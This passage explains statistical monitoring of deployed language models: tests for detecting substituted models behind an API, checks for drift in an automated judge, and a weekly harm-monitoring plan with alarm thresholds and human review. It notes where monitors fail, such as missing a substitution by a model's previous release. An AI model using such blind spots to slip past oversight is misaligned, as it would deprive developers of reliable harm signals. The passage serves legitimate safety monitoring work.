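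An honest provider can also alter the responses without replacing the model, for example by adding a system prompt. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore tests whether the responses fit any of a range of legitimate configurations. It scores how unlikely each response would be if it came from the claimed model, adjusts for shifts that affect the whole batch, and counts the responses that remain unusual. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When a substitute model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the test never detected it.

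Widening the null hypothesis can also leave a test with no power. *API-TAIL* recalibrated an adapted version of the test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) for the same range of configurations. The recalibrated test detected none of the main substitutions.

None of these methods measures harm. A one-token reply can show that a model has changed, but not whether its harm rate has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues recommend using their alerts to trigger a fuller investigation, which for a safety team means rerunning the harm evaluation.

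The judge may change too. To detect this, Li has the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labeled responses at regular intervals. Because the responses never change, only a change in the judge can shift its average score on them. One e-process tracks these scores and another tracks the product. If the first raises an alarm before the second, or shortly after it, the monitor attributes the change to the judge. This attribution was correct in all 60 runs with a new judge version and in 110 of 120 runs with a stricter judge prompt.

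Li's monitor allows the average score to fall by 0.05 before counting the change as a decline, a tolerance far too wide for a harm rate of 0.1%. The fixed set is still useful for rare harms if it includes many harmful and borderline responses. Li also found that a single e-process covering all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while separate e-processes did. This is a good reason to monitor each harm category separately.

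### A weekly monitoring plan

Suppose a developer samples a million responses a week from a deployed model, with at most one from each user to limit clustering. The developer monitors 16 categories of mild harm and four of grave harm. For simplicity, all categories in a group have the same reference rate.

For each category, the null hypothesis is that the harm rate is no higher than the reference rate plus the margin. The developer bets on a higher rate and multiplies the wealth as before. The test stays valid if the rate drifts from week to week, as OpenAI's production rates did, as long as the rate stays within the margin.

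A test that has run for many weeks without a rise in the rate of harmful outputs has lost nearly all its wealth and would be slow to detect a sudden rise. The developer therefore starts a new test for each category every Monday and keeps the old ones running. That makes 832 new tests a year for the mild harms and 208 for the grave ones.

| | Mild harms | Grave harms |
|---|---|---|
| Reference rate, per 100,000 | 100 | 2 |
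| Margin, per 100,000 | 20 | 1 |
| Rate that the test bets on, per 100,000 | 130 | 4 |
| Error budget for a year's tests | At most a 5% chance of any false alarm | At most one false alarm on average |
| Wealth that triggers an alarm | 832/0.05 = 16,640 | 208 |
| Harmful responses in one week that are enough for an alarm | 1,371 | 54 |

A count of 1,070, as in the invented data, would leave a new test for a mild harm with less than a millionth of its starting wealth. If the true rate rose to 140 per 100,000, the test would have a nearly 80% chance of raising an alarm by the end of the first week. If it rose to 130, the alarm would typically come in the third week. For a grave harm, a rise from 2 to 4 per 100,000 would typically trigger an alarm in the fourth week, which is too slow for the test to be the only protection.

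People should therefore read every response that the judge flags for a grave harm, about 80 a week in total. The tests for those categories should count only the confirmed cases. A single confirmed response that could lead to many deaths calls for immediate action, regardless of the test's wealth.

For a mild harm, an alarm sends the category to human review. Reviewers read 200 flagged responses, half from recent weeks and half from before the rise, without knowing which are which. If the share that is truly harmful has dropped sharply, the judge is probably flagging more harmless responses. If it hasn't, the developer should check whether the mix of prompts has changed, and then decide whether to withdraw the model or repair it.

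The judge also scores a fixed set of human-labelled responses every week. If its scores shift, the developer re-estimates the judge's error rates before acting on any alarm for a mild harm. If the system prompt or serving system changes, or token probabilities shift without explanation, the developer compares the old and new configurations on the same prompts without waiting for the weekly counts to rise.
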